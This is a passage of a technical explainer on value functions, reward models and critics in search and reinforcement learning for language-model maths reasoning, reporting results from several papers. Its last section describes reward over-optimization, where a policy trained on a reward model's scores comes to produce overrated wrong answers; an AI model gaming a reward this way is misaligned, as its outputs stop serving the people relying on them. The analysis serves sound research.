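In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. The step 4 + 9 = 13 is also correct arithmetic, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. A model that scores only the correctness of the steps already written should give both steps the same score, whereas a value function gives the second zero because no continuation can succeed.

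Yu and colleagues trained three scorers on the same Game of 24 solutions, generated by a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The first learned from final outcomes, the second from whether each step was valid, and the third from whether each step was valid and could still lead to 24. The table shows accuracy with 20 candidates.

| Training labels | No pruning ($b = 20$) | $b = 4$ | $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
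| Final outcomes | 65.3% | 78.7% | 76.7% |
| Valid steps | 60.3% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| Valid steps that can lead to 24 | 61.7% | 77.7% | 72.7% |

The scorer trained on valid steps helped pick finished solutions, but pruning with it was worse than not pruning. A scorer trained on outcome labels did about as well as one trained on labels that explicitly marked dead ends.

On GSM8K, the outcome-trained and step-trained scorers guided the search about equally well. The two kinds of step label agreed on 98.6% of steps in GSM8K but only 56.9% in the Game of 24. A search therefore needs a value function most on problems where valid steps often don't lead to a solution, which are rare in grade-school maths.

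### What the search gained

The same paper compares the search with picking the best of the same number of complete solutions. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.

| Problems and policy | Greedy | Best of 20 | Search, $K = 20$ | Best of 100 | Search, $K = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 38.6% | 65.5% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 58.4% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
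| Game of 24, Llama 2 7B | 11.0% | 65.3% | 78.7% | 95.3% | 98.3% |

The 84.7% on GSM8K was the best result at the time for an open model of up to 13 billion parameters. But the reward model achieved the same accuracy by picking from 100 complete solutions, so the search did not improve on it. The search helped most in the Game of 24 with 20 candidates, where it scored 13 points higher than best-of-N. In all three rows, its advantage shrank as the number of candidates grew.

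These figures slightly favour the search because Yu and colleagues report the best of several beam sizes in each case. A poorly chosen beam size could put the search well below best-of-N. With Llama 2 and 20 candidates on GSM8K, a beam size of 1 gave 55.9%, almost 10 points lower.

### Losing to plain sampling

Two of the same researchers later found that the advantage can become a disadvantage. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently and uses no scorer. They tested two 7-billion-parameter policies, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. In two further settings, they excluded one difficulty level of MATH from training and tested on it. For each setting, they trained an outcome reward model on the policy's own solutions and a process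 reward model on the Math-Shepherd labels.

Coverage is the share of problems where at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows how many percentage points higher coverage was with search than with repeated sampling, using DeepSeekMath on MATH.

| Test problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
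| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, absent from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With the outcome model, repeated sampling overtook the search at four solutions on MATH. On GSM8K, the search was about 10 points behind repeated sampling with 32 solutions. The search fell behind even though it considered eight candidates for every prefix it kept, and so generated roughly eight times as much text for the same number of finished solutions.

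The losses were larger on harder problems, where a search should be most useful, and larger still on levels absent from training. The policy had not trained on those levels either, so the losses in the last two rows can't be attributed solely to the reward model's difficulty with unfamiliar problems. The process model's larger losses may be partly due to its training data, which Yu, Li and Wang describe as noisy.

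If one of 32 independent solutions to a problem is correct, the problem counts as covered, but a user who doesn't know the answer still has to find that solution among 31 wrong ones. Coverage can therefore be higher than the accuracy of a single returned answer. A search that lowers coverage could still return the right answer more often, because a larger share of its solutions may be correct. Coverage equals accuracy when a program can check every solution, as with formal proofs.

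To find out why searches failed, the team examined searches that used the outcome model to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They ran 4 rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a candidate viable if any rollout reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the search had viable candidates at some step but discarded them all. In the rest, the policy produced no viable candidate at some step. The exact shares are uncertain because a candidate also counted as viable if a rollout reached the right answer by luck.

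### How pruning errors compound

With exact values, guiding each step can be extremely efficient. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, analyse a sampler that multiplies the probability of each possible next step by the value after it. Because every step's probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of a whole solution $y$ with $T$ steps becomes

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{V(s_t)} = \frac{\pi(y)\,R(y)}{V(s_0)}.$$

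The intermediate values cancel, and the value at the end is the reward $R$. The sampler therefore writes only correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as the original policy. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at each step half the policy's choices keep it correct and half ruin it. Only about one complete solution in a million is correct, but the guided sampler needs about two attempts per step, or 40 in total. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar advantage over best-of-N for a beam search that ranks prefixes by estimates of the policy's own probabilities. The proof assumes that the right prefix is always more probable than any other prefix of the same length.

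Errors in the scores reduce this advantage at every step. If a search keeps at least one viable prefix 95% of the time at each step, it still has one after ten steps only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the time. To raise that to 90%, it would have to keep one about 99% of the time at each step.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a general version of this argument for a search that keeps one prefix. At each step, the search can fail because the policy offers no viable candidate or because a dead end gets the highest score. Sampling more candidates makes the first failure less likely but can make the second more likely, through the same selection bias that affects best-of-N.

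In the earlier best-of-N example, 20% of the answers were correct, and 0.8% were wrong but scored higher than the correct ones. Suppose the same shares of candidates are viable and misleading at every step of a search that keeps only the top-scoring one. With 15 candidates per step, the search has an 86% chance of keeping a viable prefix at each step and a 21% chance of keeping one through all ten steps of a ten-step search. With 100 candidates, these figures fall to 45% and 0.03%.

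A larger beam should help a great deal if the errors are independent. With 100 candidates and a beam size of 8, the search in this example loses every viable prefix only if at least eight misleading candidates appear at the same step, which has a probability of less than two in a million. Yet Yu, Li and Wang also kept eight prefixes, and most of their failures still came from selection. Raising the number of candidates at that beam size didn't improve coverage and sometimes reduced it. The reward model therefore probably makes the same mistake on many similar candidates, so that several of them together push the viable ones out of the beam.

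### Search changes the policy

A search also changes what the scores should predict. The scores are the values of the data policy when it writes without guidance. During a search, the policy proposes several continuations and the reward model chooses among them, so together they form a different policy with different values.

This can make even exact scores rank prefixes wrongly. Suppose prefix A needs ten more steps, and the policy gets each one right 88% of the time, while prefix B needs one difficult step that the policy gets right 30% of the time. Without guidance, A succeeds 28% of the time and B 30%, so a perfect reward model gives B the higher score. Now suppose the search samples two candidates for each step and always recognizes a correct one. A then succeeds $(1-0.12^2)^{10}$, or 86%, of the time and B only $1-0.7^2$, or 51%, so the search should keep A despite its lower score.

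The search also determines which prefixes the scorer sees, as Joo and Klabjan note. After several rounds of selection, prefixes that the scorer rates highly are overrepresented, including ones it overrates, and the training data may contain few like them. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, found that process reward models score unfamiliar reasoning paths unreliably. They prove that a standard search's loss can grow in proportion to the number of decisions, while a search that accounts for uncertainty can slow this growth.

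It is unknown how much of the loss in coverage comes from this change of policy. Yu, Li and Wang tested on unfamiliar problems but did not retrain the reward model on prefixes from the search. Retraining it that way would help separate the effect of the policy change from ordinary errors in the scores.

### Accuracy and long reasoning models

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of the returned answer instead of coverage. It used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and the matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Picking the best of eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, and the best beam search gave 71.9%. The difference was not statistically significant, but beam search generated considerably more text. Searches that always continued the highest-scoring unfinished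 solution, whatever its length, averaged only 46% to 48%.

The correlation between the scores and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues take this as a sign of poor credit assignment, but even exact values would correlate less with the outcome at earlier steps.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. In its experiments, beam search matched best-of-N on two sets of easier problems but fell behind on a harder set. The paper suggests that noisy early scores caused the search to discard good paths.

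Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for search in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter token-level value model for reasoning models, whose solutions run to thousands of tokens. Four models of different sizes wrote the openings, and the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, completed each one from random points. This gave the value model more varied prefixes to train on, while its labels still came from a single policy's completions.

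The test of the search used 120 problems from four maths competitions, with a budget of 256 generations by the smallest model. The search chose among blocks of 4,096 tokens, and a weighted vote over the finished solutions then decided the answer.

| Scorer | Weighted vote without search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Their value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |
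| Math-Shepherd | 41.2% | 41.6% |

A plain majority vote reached 39.7%. Most of the value model's benefit therefore came from weighting the votes, and the search added 2.5 points, or about three problems. Choosing blocks at random instead of by score gave lower accuracy, so the intermediate scores contained useful information. But the search showed no such benefit when the final answer came from the highest-scoring solution instead of a vote.

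This result shows that pruning can improve the returned answer. It doesn't contradict the loss in coverage, which Wang and colleagues didn't compare directly. Errors also had few chances to compound in their search. The average solution was 11,219 tokens long, so the search made about three selections per solution, each time keeping one of two blocks. Yu, Li and Wang kept one candidate in eight, at up to 30 steps. Wang and colleagues found that smaller blocks reduced accuracy. A bad selection may also do less harm with reasoning models, because they can detect and correct earlier mistakes.

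Search had a smaller advantage over majority voting when the reasoning model was larger. With a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, search reached 56.4% and a majority vote reached 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 61.0% and 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning was becoming too different from the completions in the training data.

### Relying less on the ranking

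Yu, Li and Wang tested two ways to avoid discarding every viable prefix. The first uses the softer selection rule from best-of-N, sampling prefixes with probability proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$ for score $s$ and temperature $\tau$. The second completes each prefix once and scores the finished solution with the same reward model. The table shows how many percentage points more often each method kept a viable prefix when one was available.

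| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, absent from training | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, τ = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random selection, τ = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random selection, τ = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One rollout, its score only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| One rollout, equal mix with the prefix's score | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

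If the scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of 10 makes the best candidate at most 11% more likely to be chosen than the worst, so selection is nearly random. It still kept a viable prefix more often than the reward model's ranking did. This is less surprising because the measure requires only one viable survivor. If 13 of 64 candidates are viable, eight random picks include at least one viable candidate 86% of the time. But on average, only about one in five of those picks is viable, so random selection loses most of the guidance that makes a search worthwhile. The experiment measured single selections, not the coverage of complete searches.

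In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), the same team did run complete searches. They added a small ensemble to the outcome reward model so that its scores vary more on unfamiliar prefixes. For each place in the beam, the program draws one random version of the scores and keeps the candidate that version ranks highest. The table shows coverage on GSM8K with Mistral.

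| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

The new method recovered nearly all the lost coverage at 16 solutions, but it was 7.6 points worse than ordinary search when only one solution was needed. It also only matched repeated sampling, which generates far less text. The team reports that the new method was ineffective on MATH, where the reward model was too inaccurate.

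Joo and Klabjan address the errors that similar prefixes share. Their method chooses the set of $m$ prefixes that maximizes

$$\sum_i s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}},$$

where both sums run over the chosen prefixes, $k_{ij}$ measures the similarity of two prefixes from 0 to 1, and $B$ sets the strength of the penalty. For 16 identical prefixes the penalty is $16B$, while for 16 entirely different ones it is only $4B$. A group of near-copies therefore needs much higher scores to fill the beam.

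They tested this with a process reward model and two small policies. On MATH-500 with 64 trajectories, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy was 65.8% with best-of-N, 66.4% with ordinary search and 70.2% with the new method. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 76.8%, 76.6% and 78.8%. The paper's headline improvement of 17% to 35% comes from averaging relative gains, which are large on the AIME competitions because accuracy there started low. In one case, accuracy roughly doubled from 4.4% to 8.9% on a set of 30 problems.

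In all these methods, pruning is final. Rohatgi and colleagues instead let the sampler delete its latest step with a probability that depends on the scores, which helps when a mistake affects the scores only one step later. They prove that, for a broad class of score errors, sampling doesn't become less accurate as the text gets longer. In tests on generating balanced brackets and Python test cases, their method matched the target distribution more closely than simpler guided samplers did. They didn't test whether backtracking would recover the correct solutions that beam search loses on hard maths problems.

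## Using the model as the critic in reinforcement learning

Unlike search, which leaves the policy unchanged, reinforcement learning uses the model's scores in updating the policy's parameters, so one scoring error can affect everything the policy generates afterwards.

An outcome reward model is a natural starting point for a critic because the two are nearly the same network. Lambert describes PPO's critic as an extra copy of the language model that predicts a value at every token and learns from the returns of the policy's own rollouts. If the only reward is the final mark, the critic is trained the same way as an outcome reward model, usually with squared error. The main difference is that the critic keeps learning as the policy changes.

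In the algebra example, the data policy succeeds 40% of the time after expanding the brackets and 80% after factorising. Suppose training raises the policy's success rate after expanding to 90%, leaves the rate after factorising at 80%, and leads the policy to take each route half the time. The value before the fork is then 0.85, so expanding has an advantage of +0.05. A frozen outcome reward model still scores the prefix at 0.5 before the fork and 0.4 after expanding, a change of −0.1. Whether these outdated scores harm the policy depends mostly on λ.

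### What λ does with an error

At λ = 1 the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$, so the critic's score is only a baseline. For any function $b$ of the prefix, the average contribution of such a baseline to the policy gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

This is why λ = 1 was an easy test for Nikulkov's frozen critic, whose errors could only add noise. If the true value of a prefix is $V$ and the critic predicts $b$, the mean squared advantage there is $V(1-V) + (V-b)^2$, which is smallest when $b = V$.

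At λ = 0 the advantage is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ for every token except the last. The score before the token is still only a baseline, but the score after it now determines how much credit the token gets. An error in the later score still cancels out if it affects all possible next tokens equally, but if it affects only some of them, it changes which token the policy learns to prefer.

Suppose a three-step solution reaches the correct answer. The critic values the first two prefixes correctly but gives the third a value of 0.2 instead of 0.7.

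| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value before the step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Critic's estimate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| True advantage | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

At λ = 0, step 2 gets an advantage of −0.4 instead of +0.1, so training discourages a good step. At λ = 1, every step's advantage has the correct sign.

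The signs at λ = 1 are right partly because this solution succeeded. If it had failed, the first two steps would have received −0.5 and −0.6, although both were good. But solutions succeed 70% of the time after step 2, so over many rollouts step 2 averages 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, which is correct. At λ = 0 it gets −0.4 every time, and more rollouts don't help unless the critic improves.

At λ = 0.95, step 2 gets −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.8 = +0.36 if each step is a single token. But if the critic's score stays at 0.2 for 50 tokens before the solution ends, the weight on the 0.8 falls from 0.95 to 0.08, and step 2 gets −0.34, close to the −0.4 it gets at λ = 0.

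### Critics that rank steps poorly

At low λ, a critic has to score better next steps above worse ones. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VinePPO* on critics from ordinary PPO runs on maths problems. They sampled five next steps from the same prefix, estimated the true value of each from 256 rollouts, and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. With a 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH, the critic did about as well as random guessing for most of training and improved only slightly toward the end.

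The same critics looked healthy on the usual measure, explained variance, which is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}.$$

They reached 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. A critic can score this high without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Suppose a policy solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that gives every prefix a score of 0.95 on the easy problems and 0.05 on the hard ones has an explained variance of 0.81.

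The critic's errors also grew as solutions progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that memorization helps with early steps because they resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied. Manvi and colleagues, however, found the smallest errors in the last third.

To fix this, VinePPO replaces the critic with nine extra rollouts from each step. A step's advantage is the change in the rollouts' average result from before the step to after it. This is the λ = 0 formula with measured values in place of predicted ones. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter policy and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter one. On the same hardware, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy about 3 times as fast with the smaller policy and about 1.5 times as fast with the larger one. Accurate credit assignment therefore made up for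 the slower iterations, at least for solutions of up to 1,024 tokens.

More recent critics have the same weakness. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic's score moved in the same direction between points in a solution as the chance of success measured by rollouts. The directions matched 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the policy correctly wrote that $\sin^2 x = 0$ and then wrongly concluded that the only solution was $x = 0$. The measured chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's score rose by 0.04.

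Part of the low accuracy may come from stretches where the value hardly changes, because the measured direction of the change is then mostly noise. But in a separate test with a fixed policy, an ordinary critic's accuracy rose only from 50.7% to 51.1% when the team kept only the changes that stood out from the noise.

Their proposed critic outputs a change at each token instead of a fresh value. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success after a token are the odds before it multiplied by

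$$\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

In the original algebra example, the policy expands the brackets in 60% of its successful solutions and 90% of its failed ones. Expanding therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2/3, from 1 to 2/3, and the value falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The new critic still learns only from final outcomes, but it adds up the logarithms of such factors and converts the total into a probability.

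This critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time, or 53.9% with the noise filter, a small improvement. Yet the resulting policies scored an average of 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than ordinary PPO across the benchmarks. This suggests that the new critic also helped in other ways, for example by serving as a baseline that reduces noise.

### Why value learning fails on long solutions

Developers often initialize the critic from a preference reward model, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) does. But *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that such a reward model evaluates complete responses, while a critic has to value partial ones.

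Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that starting the critic from the reward model can ruin training on long chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths using PPO with λ = 0.95. Its solutions soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

The reward model gave early tokens low scores because the response was still incomplete, and its scores rose as the response went on. If the score rises by 0.0005 per token, a token far from the end gets an advantage of about 0.0005 × 20 = +0.01, whether the answer is right or wrong. The team found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages, and attributed the shorter solutions to this pattern.

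Their explanation is incomplete, because a bonus shared by all possible next tokens doesn't favour any of them on average. The bonus probably wasn't shared equally. A token that moves the text toward its conclusion would raise such a critic's score more than a token that starts another check.

The team's main fix was to train the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, sampled solutions from it and trained the critic to predict the final outcome at every token, which makes the critic an outcome reward model for the starting policy. They also used λ = 1 for the critic's targets during the later reinforcement learning run, because at λ = 0.95 the real reward hardly reaches the early tokens.

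| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | | 35.8% |
| PPO with both repairs | 0.90 | 34.3% |
| PPO with both repairs | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO with both repairs | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO with both repairs | 1.00 | 29.4% |

Accuracy was 12 points higher at λ = 0.99 than at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, so the pretrained critic was useful for more than that. Kazemnejad and colleagues had found λ = 1 best, but their critics had no such pretraining and their solutions were much shorter. In a shorter comparison, accuracy rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150, perhaps because the critic began to overfit.

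The score subtracted at the current prefix adds no bias to the policy gradient at any λ. When λ is below 1, however, the formula also includes later scores, and errors in them bias the update, as in the three-step example. Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no bias at any λ, but this is true only of the subtracted score.

A follow-up by many of the same researchers, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined these repairs with several others and adapted λ to the length $l$ of each solution:

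$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives a λ of 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so credit reaches further back in longer solutions. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO, a strong method without a critic. Removing critic pretraining lowered the score to 11, by far the largest drop from removing any one component. Fixing the policy's λ at 0.95 lowered it to 45.

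Solutions that hit the length limit cause a different problem. Developers often drop them from training because an unfinished answer gives little evidence about the reasoning. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dropping them from the critic's training as well as the policy's changes what the policy learns. The baseline proof assumes that training uses every sampled solution. Without the unfinished ones, the baseline's contribution is no longer zero. A critic trained only on finished solutions gives a higher baseline, which weakens the push toward finishing.

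In the idealized case they analyse, training then maximizes accuracy among finished solutions. A policy that finishes half its solutions and gets 60% of those right would score higher than one that finishes 90% and gets half of those right, although its overall accuracy is only 30%, compared with 45% for the other. In one run, which trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems, the share of unfinished solutions approached 100%. Of the three options they compared, dropping unfinished solutions only from the policy's updates was the most stable, although it didn't prevent every sudden fall in reward.

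### Training without a critic

GRPO avoids these problems by measuring its baseline, which is the average reward of the group. If two of eight solutions are correct, every token in those two gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and every token in the other six gets −0.25. The original version then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wen, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Trust the Critic More* (2026) that subtracting the group average is the λ = 1 formula with the value of the bare problem as the baseline for every token.

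The group average can't collapse, needs no pretraining and takes no extra memory, whereas the critic and its training state took 112 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter model that Kazemnejad and colleagues used. Yue and colleagues also say the group average gives a stable baseline when a reliable critic is hard to train.

When a solution fails because of an error in its last line, GRPO gives every token the same negative advantage, including the correct ones. Shan and colleagues describe this as reducing generation to a contextual bandit problem, which treats the whole solution as a single decision instead of a sequence of them. The gradient is still right on average, because correct openings also appear in solutions that succeed, but each sample gives a less precise estimate of it.

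Using the problem's average reward as the baseline, instead of a critic, can greatly increase the mean squared advantage late in a solution. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time but has reached a prefix with a value of 0.95. With an exact critic at λ = 1, the mean squared advantage there is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048. With a baseline of 0.5 it is 0.25, about five times as much. Sampling a larger group doesn't help, because it only estimates the average of 0.5 more accurately, and the right baseline for this prefix is 0.95.

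Groups also waste some computation, because every advantage is zero when the solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, add that training has to wait for the slowest solution in each group.

### A critic that reads other rollouts

Manvi and colleagues introduced a critic that uses the group differently. Before it scores a prefix, it reads other complete solutions to the same problem, together with their marks. The average mark indicates the value of the problem before any solution is written, and the solutions show which approaches work and where this policy tends to fail. The critic can compare the current prefix with them.

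This extra text gives the critic examples of the policy's behavior, which a real critic knows only imperfectly. An ideal critic would gain nothing from the text, because once the prefix and the policy are known, other rollouts carry no further information about how this one will end.

The team sampled 32 solutions to each training problem from Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with up to 32,000 tokens per solution. They trained the critic for one epoch to predict, at every token, the solution's final mark, so it is an outcome reward model with additional input. On new competition problems, its cross-entropy loss fell by about 10% each time the number of solutions it could read doubled.

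In the earlier test against eight fresh rollouts per prefix, where the ordinary critic did worst in the middle of solutions, the new critic was more accurate throughout:

| Critic | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Reads other rollouts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The error fell by more than half in each third. If these are squared errors, noise in the eight rollouts accounts for up to 0.03 of each figure, so the true errors are somewhat smaller.

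#### Why it must not see the rollout it judges

If the critic is given the completed solution, it learns to output that solution's reward. Then $V = R$ at every prefix, so every advantage is zero at any λ and the policy learns nothing.

A smaller leak can cause the same problem. Suppose the critic scores the fork in the original algebra problem after seeing only which route the policy is about to take, giving 0.4 for expanding and 0.8 for factorising. At λ = 1, the average advantage is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for expanding and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for factorising, so the policy never learns that factorising is better.

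Manvi and colleagues therefore require the extra information to be independent of the next token, given the prefix. Other rollouts and a reference answer meet this condition, but the solution's own later tokens and its mark don't. Manvi and colleagues call the condition necessary, but Venkatraman and colleagues more accurately call it sufficient, since a dependence could happen to cancel out in the gradient.

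#### The comparison of λ = 0.99 and λ = 0

The team then trained the policy on one solution for each of 1,024 problems that the policy solved only some of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 runs for the AIME and AMC competitions.

| Training | λ | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.5 | 45.6 | 72.4 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | | 19.0 | 58.1 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
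| PPO, ordinary critic | 0.99 | 17.3 | 55.1 | 78.9 | 83.8 |
| PPO, new critic | 0.99 | 16.6 | 57.4 | 79.8 | 83.5 |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0 | 11.5 | 47.8 | 71.5 | 80.4 |
| PPO, new critic | 0 | 29.3 | 70.3 | 84.7 | 86.9 |

With the ordinary critic, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 removed most of the benefit of training, and the policy ended up slightly worse than before training on MATH500 and GSM8K. With the new critic, the same change raised accuracy on all four test sets, including a gain of almost 13 points on AIME 2025. At λ = 0.99, the choice of critic made little difference.

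Manvi and colleagues attribute that last result to λ = 0.99 relying on actual outcomes instead of the critic. This can't be the full explanation for long solutions, because 1,000 tokens before the end, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00004 and the critic still determines nearly all of the credit. Setting λ to 0.99 also spreads each change in the critic's score over roughly the 100 tokens before it, which would hide the new critic's precision. The spreading may also have helped the ordinary critic, if its scores are informative over a hundred tokens but mostly noise from one token to the next.

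The experiment used a single 1.7-billion-parameter model, a fixed critic and only maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The critic also needs a long context window and requires generating other rollouts for every problem, so counting only the 1,024 training solutions understates how much computation it needs relative to GRPO. However, the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, since fine-tuning the policy on correct solutions from the whole offline dataset reached only 13.0% on AIME 2025.

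### Longer runs with better-informed critics

Two other teams gave critics extra information and kept updating them during training. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and used their critic only as a baseline (λ = 1), so its gains came entirely from reducing noise. When the task was to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic read three other rollouts and their rewards. Training with this critic worked better than using the group's average reward as the baseline, while training with an ordinary critic worked slightly worse. On Sudoku, where the critic could see the completed grid, it improved on the ordinary critic by a larger margin.

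They also tried λ = 0.999888 on a set of reasoning puzzles. This value gives the final reward a weight of 40% at the start of an 8,192-token solution. It clearly improved results over λ = 1 with both kinds of critic. Studies that compare only 0.95 with 1 can miss the benefit of values just below 1.

For critics that aren't yet reliable, the same team proposes a mixed baseline, $(1-\rho)\,b + \rho V$, where $b$ is the average reward of the group's other solutions and $V$ is the critic's estimate. Training starts with $\rho = 0$ and then adjusts $\rho$ to the value whose mixture best predicted recent rewards. The mixed baseline beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, but on Sudoku it did worse than the group average alone.

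Wen and colleagues went further and used λ = 0 in a run where policy and critic changed together. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, which a larger language model graded. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a stored solution, cut it at a random point and sample 16 continuations.
2. If the critic has been accurate on this problem and the policy has solved it at least once, stop most of these groups after 10,000 new tokens and let the critic score the endpoints. Otherwise, finish and grade every continuation.
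3. Subtract the average of the 16 values from each one to get its advantage.
4. Train the critic to predict that average from the original prefix.

GRPO's best score on a separate set of proof problems was 18.5%. The new method exceeded that score with 2.5 times less computation to generate text and peaked at 20.6%. One variant dropped the check on individual problems and used the critic on all of them once its average error was low. Its score fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten steps, while a comparable run with the check reached 15.3%.

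Shortening the pieces from 10,000 tokens to 2,000 also lowered the score, which peaked at 16.6% and then fell to 13.6%. Wen and colleagues suggest that a critic can judge a longer stretch of reasoning more accurately. Manvi and colleagues got their best results by assigning credit to single tokens, but their critic read many more rollouts and judged problems with short, checkable answers.

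## Rewarding a policy with the model's scores

When an outcome reward model serves as a critic, the reward comes from another source, usually an answer checker. A developer can also use the model's scores as the policy's reward, either in place of the checker's marks or added to them. The policy can receive one reward equal to the finished solution's score, or a reward after every step.

Errors do more harm in a reward than in a critic. At λ = 1, a critic's error at a prefix cancels out across the possible next tokens. An error in the reward doesn't cancel, because an overrated answer gets a higher reward than a correct one. Training makes that answer more likely, so the policy writes more answers like it, which are then reinforced too.

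In the earlier best-of-N example, 20% of a policy's answers were correct and scored 0.95, 0.8% were wrong but scored 1, and the rest scored 0. Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. After enough training on these scores, the policy would write only the wrong answers that score 1. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, equal to the KL divergence times a coefficient β. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here, that policy is right 94% of the time at β = 0.1 and only 14% of the time at β = 0.01.

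### Adding learned scores to a checker's marks

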